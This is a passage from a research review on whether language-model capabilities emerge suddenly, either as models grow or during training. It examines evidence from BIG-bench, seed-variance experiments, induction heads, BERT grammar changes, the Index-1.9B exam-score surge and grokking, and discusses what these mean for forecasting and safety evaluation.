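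Strict scoring is sometimes appropriate because a small error can ruin the whole result. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a wrong digit in a bank transfer can send the money to a stranger. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model can complete a dangerous task, a sudden rise in completed attempts matters even if the underlying skills improved gradually. The mirage argument implies that this rise may be easier to predict than it looks, provided the evaluator also measures partial progress.

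The formula also explains less of the steepness than the table suggests. Researchers usually measure a model's errors by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that loss falls as a power of model size, so each tenfold increase in size divides it by the same number. Raising the score on a ten-token answer from 1% to 50% requires the loss per token to fall from 0.46 to 0.069, a factor of 6.6, and that factor is the same for an answer of any length. If a tenfold increase in size halves the loss, that rise takes roughly a 540-fold increase in size.

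Longer answers therefore push the rise towards larger models but do not make it steeper on the logarithmic scale these graphs use. Exact-match scoring can explain why small models seem to have no ability and why scores rise as models grow. But if a score went from 1% to 50% over a single doubling in model size, the formula would imply that the loss on that task had fallen by 85% over the same doubling, which would itself be a jump.

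Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the metric explained emergence. For six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence, they measured the loss as well as the score. In all six, the loss improved with size even among small models whose scores were close to chance, which supports the mirage argument. However, on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at about the size where scores began to rise sharply. This suggests that the model's underlying performance, and not only its score, began to improve faster there.

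They also rescored three written tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the abilities still looked emergent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, compare sequences of words and can themselves produce sharp rises. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both scores fell steeply when the chance of an error per token rose only slightly.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

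A smooth curve can still be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation of multiple-choice scores step by step, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

The calculation starts with the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer among all possible continuations of the text. The next steps are to divide this by the total probability of the answer options and check whether the correct option has the highest probability. On a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the starting probability correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. After the division, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that strong. Checking which option had the highest probability weakened the relationship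 further.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a question has two options, and three models of increasing size give the correct one a probability of 1%, 2% and 4%. If the wrong option stays at 3%, the third model suddenly answers correctly. If the wrong option also doubles each time, from 3% to 6% to 12%, all three models answer incorrectly. The correct option's probability rises equally in both cases, so a forecaster who tracks only that probability can't predict which will happen.

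The Brier score did not solve this problem, because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. It is therefore not a reliable way to forecast how a larger model will perform, even though it turned LaMDA's sudden rises into smooth curves. This matches what Wei and colleagues saw on three multiple-choice tasks. As models grew, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers moved together at first and then separated. Scores rose when the two separated.

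### How many tasks scale predictably?

BIG-bench's emergent tasks attracted attention because they were striking, so it helps to look at standard benchmarks too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained language models of various sizes on several collections of text. For each task, Lourie and colleagues plotted the score against the model's loss on ordinary text and judged whether the points followed a simple curve that someone could extend to larger models.

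Only 18 tasks (39%) did. It would be wrong to conclude that the other 61% jumped, because Lourie and colleagues divide those 28 tasks into five groups:

| Group | What happens as models improve at predicting text | A possible jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | The score gets worse | No |
| Nonmonotonic | The score rises and falls | No |
| Noisy | The score improves, but very unevenly | No |
| Trendless | The score shows no clear trend | No |
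| Breakthrough | The score follows an S-curve, which is hard to extend from its early part | Yes |

Each group contains at least one task, so no more than 24 of the 46 tasks (52%) can be breakthroughs. Even 52% is a high estimate for jumps, because an S-curve can rise slowly. The 39% figure is therefore good evidence that forecasts for single tasks often fail, but weak evidence of how often jumps cause those failures.

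A task's group can also change with the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second study, which used some of the same training text but different model designs, prompts and test software. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a visible trend in the first study but none in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of ability. One task had an incorrect answer key in some versions of the software, so the researchers left it out.

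### The same experiment with different seeds

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from a single training run at each size. Zhao and colleagues asked what happens when only the seed changes across many runs. The seed is the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

The researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums, which require a method that works beyond the lengths seen in training. They varied the number of layers and the width of each layer, and used 200 random seeds for each model size. In a second task, models learned to count from one number to another, with 250 seeds for each size.

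At many model sizes, some runs handled the longer sums well and others failed almost completely, with few in between. Larger models were more likely to do well.

A simple example shows how this can produce a sudden curve. Suppose a failed run scores 0%, a successful one scores 90%, and the chance of success rises gradually over five model sizes:

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
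| Chance that a run succeeds | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Average score over many runs | 4.5% | 18% | 45% | 72% | 85.5% |
| One developer's results | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Another developer's results | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

The average score never rises by more than 27 points from one size to the next. But a developer who trains one model of each size has a 72% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 90% and no other change. The jump is most likely to come at size 3 or 4 (a 29% chance for each) and less likely at size 2 or 5 (7% each). In another 27% of cases, the score falls at least once as size increases, so the results look erratic. The two developers in the table might each conclude that the skill needs a certain model size, but they would name different sizes.

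Something similar happened in the counting experiment. Zhao and colleagues applied the BIG-bench formulas to each seed and found one with a steep breakthrough and another with an almost straight line, although every model had the same training data and settings. Keeping the same seed across sizes doesn't make the curve more meaningful, because a seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so each point is in effect a separate random draw.

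The clusters can even make larger models look worse. In the counting task, the average score fell and then recovered as the researchers widened the models. Successful runs improved throughout, but fewer runs succeeded at some widths.

### Do the clusters depend on the metric?

Exact-match scoring could have created the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis without grading answers as right or wrong. For each sum, they used the model's highest loss on any single token, which changes continuously as the model improves. The results still formed two clusters, most clearly at the sizes where successes and failures were both common.

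The researchers then tried a real language model, Qwen2.5, which has versions with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Because training many such models from scratch would have been too expensive, they replaced part of the last layers with random weights and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the smaller model.

| Share of MMLU questions in the training mixture | Results for the half-billion-parameter model |
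|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All runs around 25% or above |

The questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. A score near 0% means the model did not give a valid answer. The two clusters at the 10% mixture therefore separate runs in which the model relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions from runs in which it didn't. The successful runs don't necessarily show much knowledge of the subjects. With the same mixture, the larger model consistently reached 25%.

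The clusters at 10% were still there when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test gave strong evidence against a single cluster (p < 0.001). But the ordinary training loss formed one smooth cluster across the 80 runs, so a developer who watched only that would have had little warning of which runs would fail.

A third experiment trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both a correct rule based on grammar and a wrong rule that always moves the first auxiliary verb. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%. Models with six layers had more extreme results. Most applied the correct rule every time, but some applied the wrong rule every time and scored 0%.

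### What the seeds change in the debate

Some small runs already have the skill, and some much larger runs still lack it. These results count against the idea that a skill emerges at one particular size. A sudden rise within one model family may only mean that the larger model had a luckier training run than the smaller one.

The addition task still had a real threshold. No run succeeded when the model had too few layers or was too narrow, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers or at the second-smallest width. But most runs failed until the models were larger than that, so someone with one run at each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

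The results also contradict the strongest form of the mirage argument. A change of metric can smooth out a jump if strict scoring hid gradual progress, but not if one model has learned a method and another has not. That difference is real, even though the chance of success rises gradually with size.

It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier models. The addition and counting models were tiny and were tested on longer problems than they had seen in training, where results tend to vary most between runs. The Qwen experiment randomised only part of an already trained model. Frontier runs use far more data, which could make almost all of them succeed at the skills people usually test. New skills near the limit of a model's ability could still be as uncertain as 40-digit addition was for the small models. Checking this directly would require repeating a frontier run many times.

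Seeds can also affect when a skill arrives during a run. This matters for checkpoints, but comparisons between finished models can't reveal it.

### A rate per task and per range of scale

The most useful count comes from BIG-bench, because Wei and colleagues classified every task. Between the smallest LaMDA and the largest PaLM, a range of almost 20 doublings of training compute, performance on 32% of tasks went from near chance to well above it. Dividing 32% by 20 would give a misleading rate per doubling, because most of these gains appeared only in the newest and largest models.

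Of the 42 tasks that first emerged in the PaLM family, 14 had emerged by the 62-billion-parameter model. The other 28 therefore seem to have needed the 540-billion-parameter model, which used about nine times as much compute, or 3.1 doublings.

| Class of tasks | Rose above chance between PaLM 62B and 540B | Average rate per doubling of compute |
|---|---|---|
| All 210 BIG-bench tasks | 28 (13%) | about 4% of tasks |
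| The 73 tasks on which no earlier or smaller model had beaten chance | 28 (38%) | about 14% of those still at chance |

The second row is the better guide for a skill that current models lack completely. It suggests that such a skill had perhaps a 28% to 50% chance of appearing when compute rose ninefold, allowing for sampling error. The true uncertainty is greater, because all 28 cases come from the same pair of models, and a lucky or unlucky run could have affected many tasks at once. Later models can also improve on tasks that remained at chance. One of the 45 such tasks was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a puzzle set later known as ARC-AGI-1, on which scores rose sharply in 2024.

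These are rates at which skills became visible, and the rate of jumps must be lower. Some of the 28 rises may have been gradual, since there was no PaLM model between the two sizes, and strict scoring may have hidden earlier progress in others. Wei and colleagues measured loss on six LaMDA tasks, and all six showed hidden progress, which gives a rough idea of how common it is. The six were not a random sample of emergent tasks, but even if they had been, the share with no hidden progress could still be as high as 39%. That share of the 67 emergent tasks would be about one in eight of all BIG-bench tasks over the whole range of models.

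A reasonable upper estimate is that skills jumped from chance level on 13% of the tasks in this set after a single ninefold increase in compute. The rate could be only a few per cent, because none of these studies measured loss for all the emergent tasks or repeated the large training runs with different seeds.

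## How abrupt are changes within a pretraining run?

Checkpoints saved often enough can show whether a model gained a skill gradually or all at once. In the clearest cases, a language model gained a basic skill within about 1% of its pretraining run, usually near the start. The two best-studied changes, in copying and in grammar, also produced a visible drop in the loss, but other skills can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly.

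### Induction heads

The best-known change gives a model the ability to continue repeated text. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mr Dursley" and the model now reaches the word "Mr" again. A good guess is that "Dursley" comes next. A language model can make this guess with two attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also holds a record that "Mr" came just before.
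2. At the second "Mr", an induction head in a later layer compares "Mr" with these records. It gives most weight to the position with a matching record, which is the position of "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" from that position, which raises its probability as the next token.

The method works for almost any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It normally needs at least two layers, because the induction head uses the output of the previous-token head.

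*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 models through training. It measured how much each model benefits from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. The typical probability of the correct token was at most 16% higher at the 500th position than at the 50th before the change, and about 49% higher afterwards.

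Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss briefly fell more steeply. This was the only such bump in the run, and it did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings.

Some predictions got worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". After the change, the model wrongly predicted "Dursley" the third time.

Experiments on small models give good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that one layer could do work that normally takes two heads in separate layers, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier text. For large models, the evidence is only a correlation across about 15 checkpoints. The agreement among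 the 34 models is also weaker evidence than 34 independent results would be, because nearly all of them trained on the same tokens in the same order.

Pythia, a family of openly released models, shows a similar change. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested five sets of Pythia checkpoints on random sequences that appear twice. After 1.07 billion tokens of a 300-billion-token run, the models predicted the second copy hardly better than the first (a difference in loss of 0.022). At the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, the difference was 9.7, so the correct token was typically about 16,000 times as probable in the second copy as in the first. All five sets changed between the same two checkpoints.

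### Sudden gains in grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) found two linked changes in BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. In each of three training runs with different seeds, some attention heads abruptly began to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, accuracy began to rise on BLiMP, a test of whether the model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. Both changes happened during a single steep drop in the loss.

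The paper describes this drop as "consistently spanning 20K-30K timesteps", which could mean that it ran from step 20,000 to step 30,000 or that it lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The planned run was a million steps, so the drop took 1% to 3% of it.

To date each change, Chen and colleagues looked for the sharpest bend in a curve:

bend at step t = [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here f is the measure, such as accuracy, and Δ is a fixed number of steps. The formula dates a change to the step where the curve bends most. Even a smooth curve has a largest bend somewhere, so the formula can date a sudden change but can't prove that there was one. The steep drop itself is better evidence, as are continuous measures, which showed the same two changes. Strict scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues blamed for many sudden rises between model sizes, therefore can't explain the suddenness here.

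The researchers also tested whether the specialised heads mattered by adding a penalty that discouraged attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, accuracy on BLiMP was 67%, compared with 74% in normal training, and neither sudden change clearly appeared. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps did no harm and slightly lowered the loss. When the penalty lasted much longer, the specialised heads never formed properly, even after it ended.

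A jump can therefore depend on how the developer trains the model. Chen and colleagues accept that better design and training settings might make these sudden changes disappear.

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model on only 100 million words and tracked its grammatical preferences with BLiMP. They examined each of the test's 67 grammatical categories separately and concluded that the model's main preferences were in place by about step 6,000 of 30,800, or 19% of the way through. In 24 categories, the model preferred the ungrammatical sentences early on and still did at the end.

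The timing of the change in each category is uncertain. For nine categories that the model got right only late in training, one statistical method placed the change at about step 20,400 on average, and another placed it at about step 7,000.

### Skills that appear between neighbouring checkpoints

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked at narrower skills in 50 Pythia runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The four tasks were to copy a string, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and work out whether "Mary" or "John" should come next in a sentence.

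For each task, the researchers gave the model one prompt and recorded the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most probable. That token's probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. For most of the run, neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart (0.7% of the run).

The timing varied between seeds, though larger models acquired the skills earlier on average. All the runs with 160 million or 410 million parameters eventually passed the copying prompt, while some smaller ones never did. Zhao and colleagues had shown that the seed can determine whether a finished model has a skill, and the Pythia runs show that it can also affect when a model acquires one.

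To find out what had changed inside the models, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that passed a prompt with the one before it. They copied attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws on each earlier token, from the later checkpoint into the earlier one without changing its weights. They tested the heads one at a time, then transferred the patterns of the 16 with the largest effect, which recovered most of the missing performance.

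The earlier checkpoint therefore had most of what it needed for the task, but its heads attended to the wrong tokens. This result may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 16 heads using the same prompt on which they measured the improvement.

A simpler experiment suggests why such patterns can be slow to form and then appear suddenly. The researchers trained a one-layer model on strings of 16 random bits. The model had to produce 16 new bits, each depending on whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of 1s. A model that uses only two of the three still has a 50% chance of being right, so a nearly correct attention pattern is no better than a useless one. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever the model learned to produce another output bit. When the researchers adjusted the attention heads to favour the correct input bits,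 the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

The main weakness of the Pythia results is that they depend on a single prompt for each task. They show when a model first got one question right, which may not be when it acquired a general skill. Baherwani and colleagues used single prompts because different prompts for the same task were first answered correctly at different points in training. All ten of the largest models passed the main copying prompt, but only seven passed every prompt in a follow-up test. A test with hundreds of prompts would probably show a more gradual rise.

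However, the different prompts shared part of a mechanism. In the seven models that passed all of them, the most important heads for any two prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for heads chosen at random.

### The Index model's late surge

All of the changes in copying and grammar with a clear date came in the first fifth of training. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much later jump in Index-1.9B, a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. For the first trillion tokens of a 2.8-trillion-token run, the model scored about 26% on MMLU, a set of English exam questions, and about 27% on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Guessing would score 25% on both.

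Between 1.0 and 1.2 trillion tokens, the scores rose to about 33% and 36%. At the run's average speed, this took about two of its roughly 28 days. Li and colleagues could not explain the rise. Neither the mixture of training data nor the learning rate, which controls how much each step alters the weights, had changed.

The model may have already learned many of the answers, then suddenly learned how to handle multiple-choice questions. This explanation isn't in the report, but some of the report's other results help to test it.

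The two exams are in different languages, yet their scores rose together. A new skill that applies to both exams would explain this more easily than a burst of new knowledge in both languages. A general improvement in the model would also explain it.

The developers also continued training from one checkpoint in two ways. One version saw only ordinary text, while 7% of the other's training data consisted of instructions and responses. The scores at the end were:

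| Test | Ordinary text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in English) | 43.8% | 51.2% |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 43.6% | 52.4% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 61.6% | 78.9% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 63.2% | 57.8% |

The instruction data raised the exam scores by about as much as the surge did, while the HellaSwag score fell, so exam scores can rise a lot without everything else improving. The extra points didn't necessarily come from familiarity with the format, because instruction data can also teach facts.

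The report's scores for other models are harder to interpret. OLMo-7B, for example, got 72% on HellaSwag but only 27% on ARC-Easy. A model that can tell how everyday passages continue probably knows some school science, so the question format may have caused the low score. However, Li and colleagues scored the science questions both by the text of each option and by its letter, and kept the better result, so difficulty with answer letters can't be the whole explanation.

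Another, weaker objection is that it seems odd for the model to learn the format at that point, when its data had not changed. This objection is weak because the Pythia models also gained skills suddenly in ordinary training.

A better test would measure the probability that each checkpoint from 1.0 to 1.2 trillion tokens assigns to the full text of the correct answers. If that probability rose smoothly while the exam scores jumped, the format explanation would be much more likely. Outsiders can't run this test because the only intermediate checkpoint the developers released comes from later in the run.

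The format explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, an evaluator who saw scores stay near 25% over a trillion tokens of training would have badly underestimated what the model knew.

### When the changes came and how long they took

The table compares the main cases on the same scale. Its last column shows the amount of training at the end of the change divided by the amount at the start, so 2 means that total training doubled during the change.

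| Change | Start, as a share of the run | Duration, as a share of the run | Growth in total training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' large models | about 1% | about 1% | 2 times |
| Copying in Pythia | 0.4% | at most 0.3% | at most 2 times |
| Grammar in BERT, if the drop ran from step 20,000 to 30,000 | 2% | 1% | 1.5 times |
| Passing one prompt in Pythia, after step 1,000 | varies | at most 0.7% | at most 1.007 to 2 times |
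| Exam scores in Index-1.9B | 36% | 7% | 1.2 times |

The percentage of a run completed when a change occurs depends on how long the developer continues training. If induction heads form after 2.5 billion tokens, they form 1% of the way through a run of 250 billion tokens but only 0.02% of the way through a run of 15 trillion. In a run that long, the change would probably be over before anyone tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

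The last column doesn't have this problem, and it changes which cases look most abrupt. The Index surge took the largest share of its run, but total training grew by only 20% during the surge. Induction heads formed over a smaller share of their run, but total training doubled in that time.

We can't infer from these cases how often jumps happen, since researchers wrote about them because something changed suddenly. Olsson and colleagues came closest to a count when they saw a single bump in the loss in each model with more than one layer. But counting bumps in the loss would miss most sudden gains in narrow skills.

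### Why the loss can stay smooth

The loss is an average over all the tokens a model predicts, and most skills matter for only a few of them. Baherwani and colleagues point to the quantization model, a theory by Michaud and colleagues. According to this theory, a language model learns many separate skills, each abruptly, and together they produce a smooth loss curve.

Suppose, for example, that a model learns skills one at a time, each instantly, starting with the one that reduces loss the most. The second skill reduces loss by a quarter as much as the first, the third by a ninth as much, and the kth by 1/k² as much.

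| Skill | Share of the remaining loss that it removes |
|---|---|
| 1st | 61% |
| 10th | 9.5% |
| 100th | 1.0% |
| 1,000th | 0.1% |

All of these skills appear equally suddenly, but only the first few would be obvious on a loss curve. Induction heads fit this pattern because they form early and help with any text that repeats itself, which is very common. Olsson and colleagues note that learning arithmetic, by contrast, would have a tiny effect on the loss.

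A smooth loss isn't evidence for the theory, because skills that improved gradually would also add up to a smooth curve. Researchers have to look at smaller groups of predictions to tell whether skills improved gradually or suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues write that Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra developed a way to find hidden breakthroughs without deciding in advance which skills to look for. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, also report a sudden change in the words a model produced, but no sign of it in the loss. Their model had only 3.6 million parameters and learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time, so it is a weak guide to larger models.

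Benchmark scores can stay smooth for the same reason, unless many questions depend on one skill the model lacks, as the games in ARC-AGI-3 may. If Index-1.9B did suddenly learn to answer multiple-choice questions, this could have raised its scores on thousands of questions at once.

### What gaps between checkpoints hide

Howe also tested OLMo-2, another open model, which has public checkpoints at 1 billion and 21 billion tokens but none in between. At 1 billion tokens the model had a previous-token head but could not copy repeated sequences, which it could do by 21 billion. The ability may have appeared within a few hundred million tokens, as in a real jump, or developed steadily over 20 billion.

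Pythia's checkpoints are closer together, but their spacing is uneven. The developers saved one at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps. Copying appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, while the amount of training nearly doubled. Near the end of the run, the 1,000 steps between checkpoints add less than 1% to the total. A sudden change between two late checkpoints is therefore much stronger evidence of an abrupt gain than the same change between two early ones.

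If a developer tested a model ten times at equal intervals, starting 10% of the way through the run, induction heads, copying in Pythia and the grammatical changes in BERT would all come before the first test. If a change lasting 1% of the run started at a random point between two tests, the chance that a test would fall during it would be only 10%. In the other 90% of cases, the developer would see a low score on one test and a high score on the next. The Index surge was slow enough for the fourth test to fall in the middle of it.

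Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide a temporary loss of ability, and testing only the first and last checkpoints of a run could miss a skill that came and went. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model, for example, partly lost its induction heads later in training. A measure of how strongly its best head matched repeated text fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

### Forecasting a change from an earlier one

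An induction head depends on a previous-token head, so the appearance of a previous-token head might give advance warning that an induction head will form. Howe tested this on small two-layer models and an artificial language. The paper is a single-author preprint, and all of its new language models were small enough to train on one consumer graphics card.

Thirty runs had the same settings but different seeds. An alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head's score reached 0.10. Howe counted the copying skill as present once the model's loss was at least 2 lower on repeated text than on new text in two consecutive measurements.

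The runs learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after the alarm. Runs with earlier alarms almost always learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Howe used 15 of the runs to set the width of the forecast window, then predicted a 300-step window for each of the other 15. All 15 learned to copy within their predicted windows. Without the alarm, the window would have had to cover most of the 1,750 steps between the earliest and latest runs to learn copying.

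The loss predicted the order of the runs equally well, but only 50 steps in advance, when the change was already under way. Models also began to copy slightly better before the main rise, but this early improvement alone did not predict when the rise would come.

In two new settings, the rule then predicted the right window in all ten runs of a wider model that saw less repetition and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language.

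A useful alarm must also stay silent when the skill is not coming. Howe trained some models in conditions where they could not learn to copy, and found that the result depended heavily on the language:

| Language | False alarms from the previous-token head alone | False alarms when the model must also show early signs of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Original language, with no repetition | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
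| "Trap" language, with copying blocked | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In the trap language, the previous token helps to predict the next one even if nothing repeats, so the models formed previous-token heads for a reason other than copying, and the simple alarm went off every time. The stricter alarm gave no false alarms in the ten runs, and it still gave a median of 1,900 steps of warning in the runs that did learn to copy. But ten runs are too few to show that it is reliable, because zero false alarms in ten is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as high as 31%.

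A fixed warning time also turned out to depend on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, or the amount of text in each training step, made the gap between the alarm and the skill about 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the skill, which gives a better rule:

expected step of the skill = 1.19 × step of the alarm

An alarm at step 5,000 would predict that the skill appears at about step 5,950. Before the next test, Howe fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, which in this example would be steps 5,550 to 6,800. Howe found the rule only after seeing the 80 runs, but it then held in all five runs at a new learning rate.

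It would be hard to do the same for a dangerous capability in a frontier model. Researchers know which component comes before induction heads, but not the precursors of most complex skills. Measuring false alarms requires models that cannot learn the skill. Calibrating the warning time requires many runs with different seeds, and a developer usually has only one frontier run.

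## Do grokking and reinforcement learning produce late jumps?

Most of the sudden changes that researchers have dated came early in pretraining, before a developer would run safety tests. A late jump is more worrying because the model is already capable when it happens. Late jumps can occur in two well-known ways. In grokking, a network begins to handle new examples long after it has learned its training examples. In reinforcement learning, a task can stay unsolved for hundreds of training steps and then quickly become easy.

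### The delay in modular arithmetic

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues found the effect in small networks that learned modular arithmetic. To add two numbers modulo 97, you add them and keep the remainder after dividing by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The numbers from 0 to 96 form 9,409 ordered pairs. The researchers trained a network to add a random share of these pairs and tested it on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about the numbers only from how they combined.

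In their best-known example, the researchers trained a network on half of the equations for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all of these right in under 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. At the researchers' usual batch size, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the training equations.

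The late rise was spread over as many as 900,000 steps, during which total training grew tenfold, though it looks abrupt on a graph with a logarithmic time axis. Induction heads formed while total training only doubled, so this example of grokking was slow by that measure. The delay before the rise is more surprising than its speed. Someone who stopped at step 10,000, after ten times as much training as the network needed to fit its examples, would have concluded that it had learned nothing general.

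### A circuit that grows before the score moves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network, with a single layer, performs addition modulo 113. It learned the task from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network represents each number as an angle, much as a clock face represents the hours. To add a and b, it combines their angles, then gives every possible answer c a score:

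score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Each k is a frequency, which sets how far around the circle a step of one unit goes, and αₖ is the weight on that frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. With only one frequency, the closest wrong answer would still score 0.998. The network uses five frequencies, so a wrong answer that nearly matches on one usually scores much lower on the others.

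Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for them in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did if they kept only those frequencies in its output, and how well it did if they removed them. This divided the training into three phases:

| Passes through the training set | Inside the network | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Low |
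| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circuit for addition forms | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised solution fades | Rises to nearly 100% |

The circuit grew gradually for 8,000 passes while the test score hardly moved. The score rose only when the network lost its memorised answers, which had probably been outweighing the circuit's.

This offers some hope of predicting jumps, but the method needs the finished network. The researchers knew which frequencies to look for only because they had already analyzed the final version, and they had no rule for predicting when the score would rise. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, note that researchers usually derive such measures after the fact. Howe's forecasts of copying avoided this problem because induction heads depend on the same earlier component in every model.

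### Conditions that favour grokking

The delay before a network generalises depends heavily on the amount of training data. In one task that Power and colleagues studied, the network trained on about 25% to 30% of the equations, and removing one percentage point made the delay 40% to 50% longer. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, accuracy on new equations rose along with accuracy on the training set. For some operations, the network did not generalise within the time allowed, even with 95% of the equations.

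Many grokking experiments also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. This favours the circuit for addition, which needs smaller weights than a memorised table. Nanda and colleagues found that less weight decay made the delay much longer, and that their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar pressure. But the network in Power and colleagues' division example grokked without weight decay, and *To Grok Grokking* (2026) cites a two-layer network that grokked modular arithmetic without any such pressure.

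Other training choices also affect the delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes a method that makes the rise come over 50 times sooner by amplifying the slowly changing part of each weight update.

Pretraining has few of these conditions. A language model usually trains on its huge collection of text about once, so it has little chance to memorise most of it before learning general rules. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed.

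However, plentiful data removes the delay without necessarily making learning gradual. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the loss on the training sums and the loss on new sums fell sharply together, some way into training. A lack of grokking in pretraining is therefore weak evidence against sudden gains.

### The search for grokking in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, claim to have found a local form of grokking in OLMoE, an open 7-billion-parameter language model. They used ten evenly spaced checkpoints. For each of four domains (mathematics, programming, common sense and a specialised science), they took 10,000 passages from the training data and 10,000 benchmark questions.

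The researchers counted a passage as memorised from the checkpoint at which the model's loss on it became low and stayed close to its final value. Before testing each checkpoint, they lightly trained it to follow instructions. They grouped the passages by when the model memorised them and the questions by when its answers became consistently correct, then paired passage groups with question groups of similar content. In the four mathematics pairs they plotted, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for passages that the model memorised later.

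This sorting can create a leap by itself. Suppose one group contains the questions that the model answers correctly at every checkpoint from the sixth onwards. The model must have answered all of them wrongly at the fifth, or they would belong to an earlier group. Accuracy in this group therefore goes from 0% to 100% between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, even if the model's overall ability barely changed.

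The checkpoints are also about 120,000 training steps apart, roughly a tenth of the run, which is too far to show whether a rise was sudden. Low loss on a passage is weaker evidence of memorisation than the arithmetic experiments provide, because a model can predict text well without having seen it, as Li, Fan and Zhou accept.

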